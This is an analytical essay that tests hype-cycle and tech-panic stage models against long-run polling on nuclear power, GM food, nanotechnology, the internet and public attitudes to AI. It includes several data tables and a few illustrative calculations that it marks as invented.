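Steinert and Leifer concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They wanted Gartner to adopt a mathematical model, so that analysts could calculate a technology's position from measurements. Three technologies are too few to show how often Gartner's placements are wrong. But without such a model, outsiders have no calculation they can repeat to check a placement.

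In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found results inconsistent with Gartner's reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models, such as the S-shaped curve of adoption. Hype would then be something that may happen while a technology spreads, and a peak would not necessarily lead to a recovery.

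Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a 2025 literature review, *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* They found that academics and industry viewed the model differently. They saw some benefits in it, but also flaws in its methods and in how Gartner gathers information, and they thought it oversimplified complex phenomena. Like Steinert and Leifer fifteen years earlier, they called for a mathematical version tested against data.

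Studies of single fields have given the curve more support. Jun's 2012 study of hybrid cars used web searches to track ordinary users' interest. Shi and Herniman count it among the studies confirming that hype exists, and say the academic literature offers little beyond that. They also describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who collected several thousand public statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. Alkemade and Suurs found signs of hype cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies they examined.

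These results show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. Researchers who study hype probably choose fields that had some, just as people who collect examples of panics choose technologies that people feared. The three biofuels also provide less evidence than three independent tests would, because they were in one country and the same oil prices and government policies affected all of them.

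### Attention as a stand-in for expectations

The Dutch study has an advantage over most of the others because Alkemade and Suurs recorded what people said they expected, while a count of articles or searches measures only how much attention a technology got. A solar company's bankruptcy can produce hundreds of articles, so the count may rise as investors lose hope.

Search counts are also an ambiguous measure of expectations. People may look up hybrid cars because they are excited about them, plan to buy one, or need to repair one they own. As more people own the cars, searches could rise even if nobody's expectations changed. A researcher who saw searches peak, dip and rise again might then conclude that expectations had recovered, when the second rise came from owners looking for repairs.

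When the vertical axis of Gartner's hype curve showed visibility, counting news articles was a reasonable way to test where the firm had placed a technology. The axis now shows expectations, so the model is harder to refute, because Gartner can answer any mismatch by saying the curve doesn't describe news coverage.

### Technologies that change their names or disappear

Following a technology from one chart to the next also requires deciding whether it is still the same technology. Linden and Fenn explained that some technologies split, as grid computing (linking many computers to work as one) did when users began to treat commercial and scientific grids differently. Others merge, as machine learning, from AI, and regression models, from statistics, did in the 1990s to become data mining. Some join the charts late, such as the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006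 without ever having been at the peak.

How a tester counts technologies that vanish from the charts can change the result considerably. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies complete the curve under their original names and 30 vanish partway through. If the tester counts all 30 as failures, 20 percent follow the curve. If ten of the 30 recovered under a new name and the tester counts them as successes, the share is 30 percent.

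Some technologies that seem to have failed are also just slow to recover. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among their "ghosts". Streaming has since made it an ordinary way to watch films, but a test in 2004 or 2006 would have counted it as a technology that fell and did not rise. The Economist's six in ten must include some technologies that will recover later. The magazine acknowledged this when it wrote that some had not come back "or at least not yet".

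These problems make the curve look less common than it is. The analysts' rule against moving a dot backwards has the opposite effect, and it is hard to say which bias is larger.

The published shares also apply only to technologies that Gartner chose to chart. The firm tends to choose ones that are already attracting attention, which are more likely to have a peak than obscure inventions are. The share of all inventions that goes through the whole curve could be much lower than a fifth.

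### How reliable a placement is

Anyone who tests the hype curve against Gartner's charts is relying on the judgement of the analysts who drew them. The analysts settle placements by consensus, and people who work together and read the same press can easily agree on something wrong. Gartner could check how reliable their judgement is by asking two groups of analysts to place the same fifty technologies without conferring. If the groups often put a technology in different phases, much of its movement from one year's chart to the next might come from changes in which analysts took part.

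In October 2026, Gartner (2026) described some of the technologies on its latest AI chart as "repositioned" and others as moving faster than expected. These corrections help clients, but they also show that anyone who used the earlier chart to make a decision relied on a wrong placement or expected speed. A revision in either direction within a year or two would matter a great deal to a forecaster, because most forecasts of opinion cover that period.

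### What "at its peak" should do to a forecast

Nobody can be sure that expectations for a technology have peaked until they have fallen, so an analyst who places a technology at the peak today is predicting a fall. The value of that prediction depends on how often such predictions are right.

Without any placement, the table of 100 technologies gives a 50 percent chance that a technology will fall into the trough at some point. A placement should raise that figure if analysts put more of the technologies that later fall at the peak than of those that don't. The chance that a technology at the peak will fall is then:

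chance of a fall = placed at the peak and later fell ÷ all placed at the peak

Nobody has published these numbers for Gartner's analysts, so the four cases below are invented. The last column is the chance of a fall multiplied by 0.4, the share of technologies that recover after a fall.

| Analysts' skill | Placed at the peak, of the 50 that fall | Placed at the peak, of the 50 that don't | Chance of a fall | Chance of a fall and a recovery |
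|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| Moderate | 30 | 15 | 67% | 27% |
| High | 40 | 5 | 89% | 36% |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 100% | 40% |

Even if the analysts were never wrong, a technology at its peak would be more likely to fall and stay down than to complete the curve. When analysts place a technology at its peak, a forecaster should therefore become more confident that expectations will drop. How much more confident depends on how accurate the analysts have been. The forecaster has much less reason to predict a recovery.

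The placement should have even less effect on a forecast of whether the technology will eventually succeed. In the table of 100 technologies, 40 percent of those that fall into the trough reach widespread use, as do 40 percent of those that never fall, so knowing that a technology is about to fall doesn't change the forecast. If one in five of the technologies that leave the trough stall later, certainty that a technology will fall would lower its chance of success only from 40 percent to 32 percent.

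By The Economist's figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40 percent chance of recovering. That is roughly the same as Raskino's figure for all the technologies on the charts, so a slump is no reason for extra optimism, though the magazine described technologists who took investors' anxiety about AI in 2024 as evidence that AI would go on to dominate.

But The Economist went too far when it suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide to AI's future. Even if six in ten technologies never recover from the trough, four in ten do. The article also appeared when the shares of Western AI companies had dropped by 15 percent in about a month, a much smaller fall than the dotcom crash. Two years later, Gartner reported that investment in AI remained strong. One case can't disprove the six-in-ten estimate, but it shows the risk of treating a month of bad news as the start of a trough.

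Uncertain timing weakens the forecast further. Suppose the analysts have moderate skill, so that a technology at its peak has a 67 percent chance of falling, and the fall is equally likely to begin in any of the next four years. The chance that it begins in the next year is then about 17 percent. Even if the fall were certain and equally likely to begin in either of the next two years, that chance would be 50 percent. The persistence forecast will therefore usually be the best single guess of next year's reading, though a warning that a fall may be coming is still useful.

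All these figures concern the expectations of companies and investors. Forecasting public sentiment also requires knowing how often it falls when those expectations fall, which none of these tests measured. If public sentiment fell in half of those cases, the 67 percent chance of a fall in expectations would mean a 33 percent chance that public sentiment falls with them.

### A guide for managers

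Defenders of the hype cycle can reply that it was never meant to be a statistical law. Linden and Fenn called it "a useful educational tool" and told companies that other methods, such as scorecards that rate technologies against one another, work better for deciding which to adopt. They also credited Howard Fosdick and others with observing that hype comes before maturity. A manager can accept this without believing that most technologies recover.

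Linden and Fenn's advice to buyers is also consistent with the tests. If six in ten technologies in the trough never recover, a manager would waste money by buying all of them after the crash, but would miss the four in ten that do recover by ignoring them all.

But if the hype cycle is only a guide that warns people against being carried away, it can't predict whether or when a particular technology will recover. Someone who argues that a slump in enthusiasm for AI will pass because the curve goes up again is treating the curve as a law, so they can't defend it as only a guide when a technology stays down.

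Gartner also presents the hype cycle as a forecast. It tells clients that the method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time", and it estimates how long each technology will take to reach the plateau. Steinert and Leifer described the model as a strong influence on large companies' strategy and investment. If enough companies delay buying a technology because Gartner has placed it in the trough, its suppliers will lose sales, and the placement will look more accurate than it was.

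Gartner could test its forecasts without any new theory. It has three decades of charts, and it could use Linden and Fenn's threshold of about 30 percent adoption to determine when each technology reached the plateau. The firm could take every technology it expected to get there within two to five years, including those it later renamed or dropped, and publish how many arrived on time. It could then compare its record with a simple rule, such as predicting that every technology will take ten years.

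## What long-run surveys show about nuclear power, modified food, nanotechnology and the internet

Few technologies have been covered by surveys that ran long enough to show how the public, rather than companies and investors, felt about them over many years. Nuclear power has the longest American record. Genetically modified (GM) food has a European one, nanotechnology has several surveys from the 2000s, and the internet has a shorter series that began after most Americans were online.

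Nanotechnology is especially useful for testing forecasts because scientists publicly predicted, before most of the surveys, that opinion could turn from admiration to disgust.

### Nuclear power

Americans were hopeful about atomic power before it was commercially available. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's polling archives, reports that in 1945, 48 percent expected industry to use it daily within ten years. In 1964, a few years after the first American nuclear power station opened, 45 percent thought nuclear power would be a benefit to mankind and 28 percent thought it would be a curse.

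Polls differ on how popular nuclear power then became. According to *Nuclear Cognition*, surveys consistently found 70 to 80 percent in favour until about 1977. But in a 1976 poll, only 48 percent favoured building more plants and 31 percent opposed it. Leaving out people with no opinion raises the 48 percent to 61 percent, which explains part of the gap.

Pollsters have asked three main questions since then, and the answers differ a great deal.

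| Year | Favour building more plants | Favour using nuclear energy for electricity | Favour a plant in their own area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 48% | | |
| 1978 | | | 35% |
| 1994 | | 57% | |
| 1999 | 26% | | |
| 2001 | | | 34% |
| 2007 | | | 40% |
| 2010 | | 62% | |
| 2016 | | 44% | |
| 2019 | | 49% | |
| 2020 | 43% | | |
| 2025 | about 60% | 61% | |
| 2026 | | | 45% |

Only the middle column comes from one pollster asking one question. Most of its readings appear in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* The other two columns combine polls from different firms, so small changes in them mean little.

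The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 is the best-documented example of opinion reacting to a shock, because pollsters ran more than forty polls in the months that followed. Harris pollsters had been asking since 1975 whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, supporters led by 26 points before the accident and by one point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August and disappeared in the autumn, when a commission published its report on the accident. In January 1980 the lead was 12 points.

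A forecaster in April 1979 who predicted that January reading by repeating the latest lead of one point would have missed by 11 points. One who expected the alarm to pass and the old lead of 26 points to return would have missed by 14, giving a skill score of 1 − 14/11, or about −0.3. Fear did fade, as the tech panic cycle predicts, but only about half of the lost lead returned, and the model doesn't specify how much to expect.

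On another question, opinion had turned before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, Harris found that people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35, a sharp reversal of its earlier results. CBS News and The New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and got nearly the same answers. An analyst who looked only at the dates of accidents would therefore have placed this shift too late. *Nuclear Cognition* links the wider loss of support partly to the growing anti-nuclear movement, which doesn't have a single date.

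After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, for the first time a majority of Americans, 62 percent, opposed building more nuclear plants. The opposition lasted, as Rosa pointed out in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, and in March 1999, 60 percent were opposed and 26 percent in favour. Anyone who predicted in 1986 that fear had peaked and would now subside would have seen little decline in opposition thirteen years later, while a forecast of no change would have missed by only two points.

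Rosa, a sociologist, concluded that the public's apprehension ran deep, yet Gallup had found 57 percent in favour of using nuclear energy in 1994. Both can be true, because many people accepted existing plants but didn't want more. In April 1986, people who opposed new plants split almost evenly on the existing ones, with 47 percent wanting them to keep running and 45 percent wanting them shut. Whether support for nuclear power "recovered" in the 1990s depends on the survey question. Any recovery is also hard to date, because pollsters rarely asked about nuclear power between the early 1990s and the early 2000s.

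The wording of a question affects the answers at least as much as its subject does. *Resources* compared twelve questions from the Three Mile Island polls that linked new plants with a statement about safety, and found that the strength of the assurance could change opposition by 40 points. Mentioning that the plants generate electricity also raises support. In one survey, nearly 20 percent of the people who said they opposed nuclear energy later said the country should rely on it more. Poll answers can therefore shift even when people haven't reconsidered their views on nuclear power.

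Support for using nuclear energy peaked at 62 percent in 2010. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Afterwards, 38 percent of Americans said the accident made them less likely to support new plants, while 57 percent said it had no effect. Innovation News Network describes a survey series that ran from 2006 to 2022. Among people with an opinion, support for new reactors was above 50 percent before the accident, below 50 percent for nearly a decade afterwards, and above 50 percent again by the last surveys.

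Gallup recorded its lowest support for nuclear power five years after Fukushima, so the accident is a poor explanation for it. Support fell from 51 to 44 percent in a single year, and from 68 to 53 percent among Republicans (Common Dreams, 2016). Gallup thought opinion was responding to energy prices, since support had risen with the price of oil in 2010 and reached its low during an oil glut. *Nuclear Cognition* likewise found that long swings in support followed perceptions of energy scarcity more than the risks of nuclear power. Oil prices were also falling in the 1980s, which may explain some of the change in opinion after Chernobyl.

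The latest recovery fits this explanation less well. Support for using nuclear energy rose from 49 percent in 2019 to 55 percent in 2023 and 61 percent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* found a similar rise in support for building more plants. But the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, while support was rising. Bisconti (2026) found that, within a single survey, people who think energy is a serious problem tend to like nuclear power more, but that link need not explain changes from year to year. Gallup suggested that people were becoming more open to nuclear power as a low-emission source.

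Local opposition has eased much more slowly. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46 percent wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 percent would oppose a plant in their area, down from 63 percent when Gallup first asked in 2001.

The polls up to 2010 could be made to fit a hype curve, with a peak in the mid-1970s, a trough after Chernobyl and then a recovery. The curve predicts a plateau after that, but support for using nuclear energy fell 18 points in the next six years and regained 17 in the following nine. The tech panic cycle doesn't fit the early years well. If people grow calmer as they use a technology, opposition should have been highest in the late 1950s, but the majority turned against new plants only after the country had lived with reactors for more than twenty years.

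The issue-attention cycle is better at explaining attention. The number of questions pollsters asked about nuclear power jumped after each of the three big accidents and then dropped. The cycle doesn't explain support, which changed a lot in years when hardly anyone was paying attention.

The thermostatic model also does poorly here. Rosa noted in 2001 that nobody had ordered a new American reactor since 1978. If people had been comparing the supply of reactors with the supply they wanted, demand for new ones should have grown during those years, but it fell. People may not have noticed how many plants the country was building. A forecaster would also have had to predict accidents, fuel prices and the success of a protest movement, and choose between three survey questions with different histories.

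### Genetically modified food

The data on European opinion of GM food come from surveys that the European Commission ran in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010. The last, *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, had 30,800 respondents in 32 countries. One of its questions was whether the development of GM food should be encouraged.

Opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by three to one on average, and supporters were not a majority in any country, according to the news site Nanowerk's summary of the survey results. Support had fluctuated since 1996, but the trend was downward. People mainly worried that the food was unsafe, but they also saw no benefit in it and felt it was unnatural.

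This looks like the rise in the tech panic cycle without the decline. ITIF's model partly allows for that, since most European shops kept GM food off their shelves, so few people could get used to it. But a forecaster in 1999 who placed GM food in the Rising Panic stage would have expected a peak and then a decline. To foresee that no decline would come in the next eleven years, the forecaster would have had to predict what shops and governments would do, which the model does not cover.

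Americans should be a better test, since food containing modified maize and soya has been common in the United States since the late 1990s. Chinn and Hasell, in *Uniquely disgusting*, describe the American public as still sceptical more than a decade later, despite a scientific consensus that GM food is safe to eat. A defender of the panic cycle can fairly answer that many Americans don't know they are eating it, and people can't get used to something they haven't noticed. But this changes the model. People would then become calm because they know they are using a technology, not simply because they use it, and a forecaster would need to measure that awareness.

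Chinn and Hasell also tested whether disgust explains the resistance. They took physiological measurements from 73 people and asked them for their views. Disgust seemed to contribute to scepticism towards GM food but not towards other food and health technologies. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, disgust affects opinion of some technologies and not others, and a model with the same stages for every technology would miss that difference.

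The phrase "GM food" may keep support low. In an experiment with 1,470 American adults, Tallapragada, Hardy and colleagues varied how abstractly they described the technology (*Impact of Abstract Versus Concrete Conceptualization of Genetic Modification (GM) Technology*, 2021). Concrete language increased support for particular applications, for genetic modification in general, and for buying the products. If a pollster replaced a general question with one about a blight-resistant potato, support might therefore appear to recover only because the wording had changed.

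European attention may have moved away from GM food, as Downs would expect. According to the EU Agri-Food Platform's *Food safety in the EU* (2025), Europeans' greatest worries about food in 2025 were pesticide residues, environmental pollutants and additives. This doesn't show that people have come to accept GM food, because someone can worry more about pesticides and still refuse to eat it. To find out, pollsters would have to ask the old question again.

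The surveys also don't show an early period of enthusiasm that then collapsed. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports that the Dutch philosopher Arie Rip argued there never was one, because genetic engineering was debated critically from the beginning and public unease about altering genes went back well into the 1970s. The European trend on GM food starts in 1996, too late to test this. If Rip is right, the peak of a hype curve drawn for GM food reflects enthusiasm among investors and scientists, not the public.

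### From wow to yuck

The supposed collapse of enthusiasm for GM food became the basis of a forecast about nanotechnology. In April 2003, the chemist Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University in Texas, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that her centre spoke of a technology's "wow index". She said that new technologies usually begin with strong public support because people hear about the benefits. Concerns follow and, if the industry handles them badly, turn "wow" into "yuck". GM food had gone from "yuck" to "bankrupt", and Colvin thought that nanotechnology, which had a very high wow index, could go the same way. She said its yuck index was already rising, partly because of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about swarms of predatory robots too small to see.

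The idea spread beyond the hearing to Kulinowski's 2004 article *Nanotechnology: From "Wow" to "Yuck"?*, which noted that critics were starting to raise concerns ranging from environmental devastation to the effects of improving human performance.

Colvin's forecast was better than most uses of a stage model because she made it before the outcome was known and said which way opinion would go. She also proposed preventing the turn by funding research on nanotechnology's social consequences. The Human Genome Project's founders had set aside three to five percent of their budget for that purpose, and Colvin credited the resulting debate with keeping opposition small. She guessed that less than one percent of nearly a billion dollars of nanotechnology funding went to such research, and she asked Congress for five percent.

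That condition makes Colvin's forecast hard to score, because if the public didn't turn against nanotechnology, Congress might have taken her advice. She also gave no date. Still, surveys could check one implication of her account. If early and open debate prevents the turn, opinion should stay favourable among people who have heard the debate.

Surveys found that most people had heard very little about nanotechnology. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, a 2010 review, reported that about half of people in a typical survey had no opinion and that the rest saw more promise than risk. Researchers who pooled the decade's surveys in 2009 found that people who saw more benefits than risks outnumbered those who saw more risks by three to one, with 44 percent undecided. In an earlier comparison, 50 percent of Americans expected nanotechnology to improve life over the next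 twenty years and 4 percent expected it to make life worse. In Europe the figures were 29 and 6 percent, and more than half said they didn't know.

Surveys that asked the question in different ways found the same mild approval. Peter D. Hart's polling firm asked people directly whether benefits would outweigh risks. Other teams asked about lists of specific risks and then specific benefits, to make sure that people had considered both. Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the approval was real.

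A few researchers followed the same people over time, which is the best way to see opinion turn as it happens. For *Envisioning Emerging Nanotechnologies* (2011), Priest, Lane and colleagues interviewed 76 people in South Carolina in 2007 and surveyed them three more times by the end of 2009. At the start, 70 of the 76 thought nanotechnology would improve life over the next twenty years. Awareness of its risks rose between the first and second surveys. At the end it was still higher than at the start, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The study found little sign that concern was building or that people were splitting into camps, as Kahan and colleagues' volunteers had done after reading two paragraphs. Priest and colleagues thought society might be playing down nanotechnology's risks.

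The panel was not a probability sample, it included members of a business club and an environmental group, and only 34 people stayed to the end. Those who dropped out may have cared less about the subject. But widespread public disgust would probably have shown up in a group that included environmental campaigners, and the panel's results match those of the larger surveys.

Americans remained less concerned about nanotechnology than experts were, despite efforts to warn them. According to Priest and colleagues, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, spent considerable effort and money trying to make the public aware of health and environmental problems. Colvin's remedy is an unlikely explanation for the calm, since a debate could hardly have reassured the half of the public that hadn't noticed it. Indifference is the simpler explanation, because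 people encountered nanotechnology in sunscreens and tennis balls and had little reason to think about it.

Colvin's forecast depended mostly on her choice of precedent. *Narratives for Nanotech* observed that there was practically no history of public reaction to nanotechnology, so anyone trying to predict it had to rely on earlier episodes, such as atomic energy, space science, cold fusion, stem cell research and GM food. No stage model provides a rule for choosing among these episodes, which ended very differently. A forecaster who picked space science would have expected pride, while one who picked cold fusion would have expected embarrassment followed by silence.

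Scientists may have chosen GM food because it was the outcome they feared. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia" and thought that much of the concern about public fear came from people inside the field. His 1982 studies offer some support, as they found that the public was less negative about chemistry than chemists expected, although chemists were still more positive than the public. The effect of *Prey* was also doubtful, because few people had read it, and most of those who had were more interested in nanotechnology and more positive about it afterwards.

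Another witness at Colvin's hearing, the political scientist Langdon Winner, also described a sequence, in which promoters speak first and most loudly, and the wider public later takes notice, asks about the drawbacks and may want a say. He told the committee he doubted that anyone knew enough to judge the competing predictions, and he suggested that panels of ordinary citizens, chosen like juries, should examine the issues early. His sequence describes who is talking at each point, so it can be right even if most people never form a view.

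A forecaster who predicted in 2003 that each new survey on nanotechnology would find mild approval and many people with no opinion would have been right throughout the 2000s. The forecast could still fail later, since a serious injury from a nanoscale product might cause the alarm that Colvin feared. But that alarm would be a response to the injury, as she would probably have said.

### The internet, after almost everyone was using it

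Sentiment about the internet changed late. In 2014, when more than eight in ten American adults were online, 76 percent of the internet users among them told the Pew Research Center that the internet had been mostly a good thing for society. In 2018, 70 percent said so. The share who said it had been mostly bad hardly changed, while the share who volunteered that it was some of both rose from 8 to 14 percent.

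The six-point decline is modest, and Pew found a much larger one when it asked about technology companies. The share of Americans who said these companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 17 to 33 percent. Americans viewed social media even more negatively. In 2020, 64 percent said its effect on the country was mostly negative and 10 percent said mostly positive.

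ITIF's model can't easily explain this order of events. It predicts that fear should have faded by the time most people were online, but approval was high when internet use was already common and fell afterwards. The obvious possible causes are two news stories that broke between the surveys. Americans learned that Russian agents had used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, and that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. No experiment can confirm that these stories lowered approval, but their timing fits, and nobody using a stage model in 2014 could have foreseen them.

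About two-thirds of American adults already used social media by 2015. Even if a defender is right that social media is a new technology whose own panic peaked around 2018, that panic would have come after the technology had spread. Starting a new cycle whenever opinion turns is also a form of retrofitting.

Most people who judge the internet harshly don't want to give it up. In Pew surveys, 90 percent of internet users said in 2014 that it had been a good thing for them personally, and 88 percent said so in 2018. Familiarity may well reassure people about what a product does to them without easing their worries about what it does to others. Teenagers show the same gap. In a Pew survey from autumn 2024, 48 percent said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 percent said this of themselves. Surveys can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether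 people have got used to something, depending on whether they ask about society or about the respondent.

Those teenagers are also a small test for Orben, who expects worry about one technology to end when the next one arrives. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 32 percent of them thought the effect on their peers was mostly negative. Two and a half years later the share was 48 percent, even though chatbots had become a new thing to worry about. Two surveys of teenagers don't refute a theory that is mainly about parents and politicians, but the teenagers' worry did not shift to the new technology as quickly as the theory would suggest.

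Investors' expectations of the internet followed the hype curve closely, through the dotcom boom, the crash of 2000 and the long recovery. But public approval of technology companies fell about fifteen years after the crash, while the share prices of the largest ones were rising strongly. A forecast of public opinion based on investors' mood would have predicted a rise in approval.

### Four paths side by side

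| Technology | Start | Turning point | Likely cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | More support than opposition in the mid-1970s | Against local plants by 1978, against new plants generally after 1986 | Protest movement, accidents, energy prices | By 2010, lost by 2016, regained by 2025 |
| GM food, Europe | Contested when the trend began in 1996 | No sharp turn, a gradual decline to 2010 | Safety fears, no visible benefit, a sense of unnaturalness | None by 2010 |
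| Nanotechnology, United States and Europe | Mild approval, many people with no opinion | None in the surveys of the 2000s | Few people gave it any thought | None needed |
| Internet and technology companies, United States | Strong approval in 2014 and 2015 | Between 2015 and 2019 | Probably scandals over elections and personal data | No sign by the mid-2020s |

The clearest similarity between the first two cases is the importance of benefits. Nuclear power gained support when people felt they needed the energy, and *Nuclear Cognition* reports that perceived benefits predict acceptance better than perceived risks do. European shoppers saw no benefit to themselves in GM food. A forecaster might therefore learn more by asking whether people think they benefit from a technology than by asking how long it has been around. Two cases can suggest this idea, but it would need testing on technologies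 that weren't used to form it.

One clear exception can refute the claim that opinion always passes through the same stages, but four cases are much weaker evidence about how often it does. Suppose none of the four followed the tech panic cycle, which requires a strict reading of the nuclear case. If half of all technologies followed the cycle, the chance of drawing four that didn't would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If three in ten did, the chance would be 24 percent. So the four cases make it unlikely that the cycle is the usual path, but a substantial minority of technologies could still follow it.

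Even that calculation wrongly treats the four technologies as a random sample. Pollsters ask repeatedly about technologies that people argue over, so inventions that caused a brief scare and were forgotten rarely have a series of polls, though ITIF's model describes those cases best. Inventions that caused no scare, such as the telephone, can also be missing because nobody thought to ask about them. The four cases aren't independent either, since fear of repeating what had happened to GM food shaped both the funding and the study of nanotechnology.

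How a technology is classified can also depend on the year of the assessment. Based on Gallup's polling, nuclear power would have counted as a recovery in 2010, a failure in 2016 and a recovery again in 2025. The European survey series on GM food dropped its old question in 2010, and nanotechnology surveys became less frequent once it was clear that there was little to report. The table's entries for GM food and nanotechnology therefore describe opinion at the time polling stopped or declined, and opinion may have changed since.

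## What stage models predicted for AI, and what the polls then showed

Anyone who fits stages to the history of nuclear power or GM food already knows how opinion moved. A few people placed AI on a stage model's curve and published the placement before the next polls came out, so their claims are closer to real forecasts, although none of them named a poll or a date.

### Where the models put AI

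Grady and Castro published their analysis in May 2023. They dated the first alarm to 2022, when an artist won a prize at an American state fair with an AI-generated picture. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months. By the time they wrote, Italy's data protection authority had banned it, and more than 25,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. Grady and Castro judged that the panic was in its second stage and "not yet at the height of hysteria". ITIF's press release, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, implied that the peak was close. Since the model's next stage is a decline, they were in effect predicting that fear of generative AI would soon peak and then fade.

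Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023, just past the peak in 2024, and in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. These placements describe companies' expectations, but they allow a test of the two assumptions about how the public follows investors. Between 2023 and 2025, either the share of people with a positive view should have dropped or, if high expectations frighten people, worry should have dropped.

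In December 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, wrote in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash* that AI panic "reached a peak and then fell down" that year. By panic she mainly meant talk of human extinction and the laws it had inspired. As evidence, she cited the European Union AI Act's lead author, who had come to think the law's reach was too broad, and the California governor's veto of SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. She borrowed ITIF's phrase "point of practicality" for the moment the panic began to backfire.

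Weiss-Blatt said that her subject was the news, and her evidence concerned officials and politicians, so a poll showing growing public worry would not prove her wrong about them. But Grady and Castro's model predicts that the public will calm down along with everyone else, so her review can confirm that model only if polls also show the public calming down.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

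Regular polling on AI is recent, so much of the evidence on attitudes before 2021 comes from newspapers. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), studied thirty years of coverage in The New York Times. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009, and it was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. In later years, worries about losing control of AI, ethics and jobs grew, but so did hopes for AI in health care and education.

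A single measure of sentiment could have missed this, because hope and fear were growing together. The newspaper's tone was also a poor predictor of poll results. Roser points out that when Pew first asked Americans in 2021 how they felt about AI in daily life, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one.

### Two surveys, two histories

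Two American polling organisations, Gallup and Pew, have asked about AI every year since 2023. Gallup, working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Pew asks about concern and excitement. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's full series.

| Year | Gallup: more harm | Gallup: equal | Gallup: more good | Pew: more concerned | Pew: equally both | Pew: more excited |
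|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | | | | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Gallup's results fit the tech panic cycle for two years. In the first Bentley-Gallup survey, conducted on 8–15 May 2023, the same month as Grady and Castro's report, 40 percent of respondents saw more harm than good in AI. A year later the share was 31 percent. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributed most of the drop to people over 30. The share was still 31 percent in 2025, when Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) described Americans as more comfortable with AI as it became more common at home and at work. This is very close to ITIF's explanation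 of why panics end. In May 2026, however, the share rose to 39 percent.

Sampling error can't explain these changes. Gallup interviewed between 3,007 and 5,835 people each year, so even if weighting reduces the precision of its surveys as much as it does Annenberg's, the margin of error on a year-to-year change is only about three points.

Pew's surveys have shown the rise in concern that the panic cycle predicts, but not the decline. Concern rose 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Part of the rise since 2021 may come from wording, because Pew's first question opened with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".

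The questions may explain the difference. A person can think AI does as much harm as good and still feel uneasy about it. Grady and Castro wrote about fear, which is closer to Pew's question than to Gallup's. If they had named a survey in 2023, the evidence since then would be much easier to interpret.

Gartner's placements also match the polls poorly. While generative AI went from peak to trough, the share of people who were positive about AI stayed between 10 and 13 percent in both series, so the public had little enthusiasm to lose. Worry fell in Gallup's survey but not in Pew's. The fall would make sense if high expectations frighten people, but the same explanation for the 2026 rise in worry would require companies' expectations to have recovered by then.

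### Young adults and their parents' generation

The national figures also hide age groups moving in opposite directions.

| Group and measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29, Gallup: more harm than good | | | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| 18–29, Pew: more concerned | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49, Pew: more concerned | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
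| 50–64, Pew: more concerned | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over, Pew: more concerned | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In Pew's data, concern among Americans aged 50 to 64 looks like a panic cycle. It jumped in 2023 and has fallen every year since, from 59 to 47 percent. Among adults under 30, concern stopped rising in 2024 but then rose 16 points in two years. Gallup found the same increase among young adults, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

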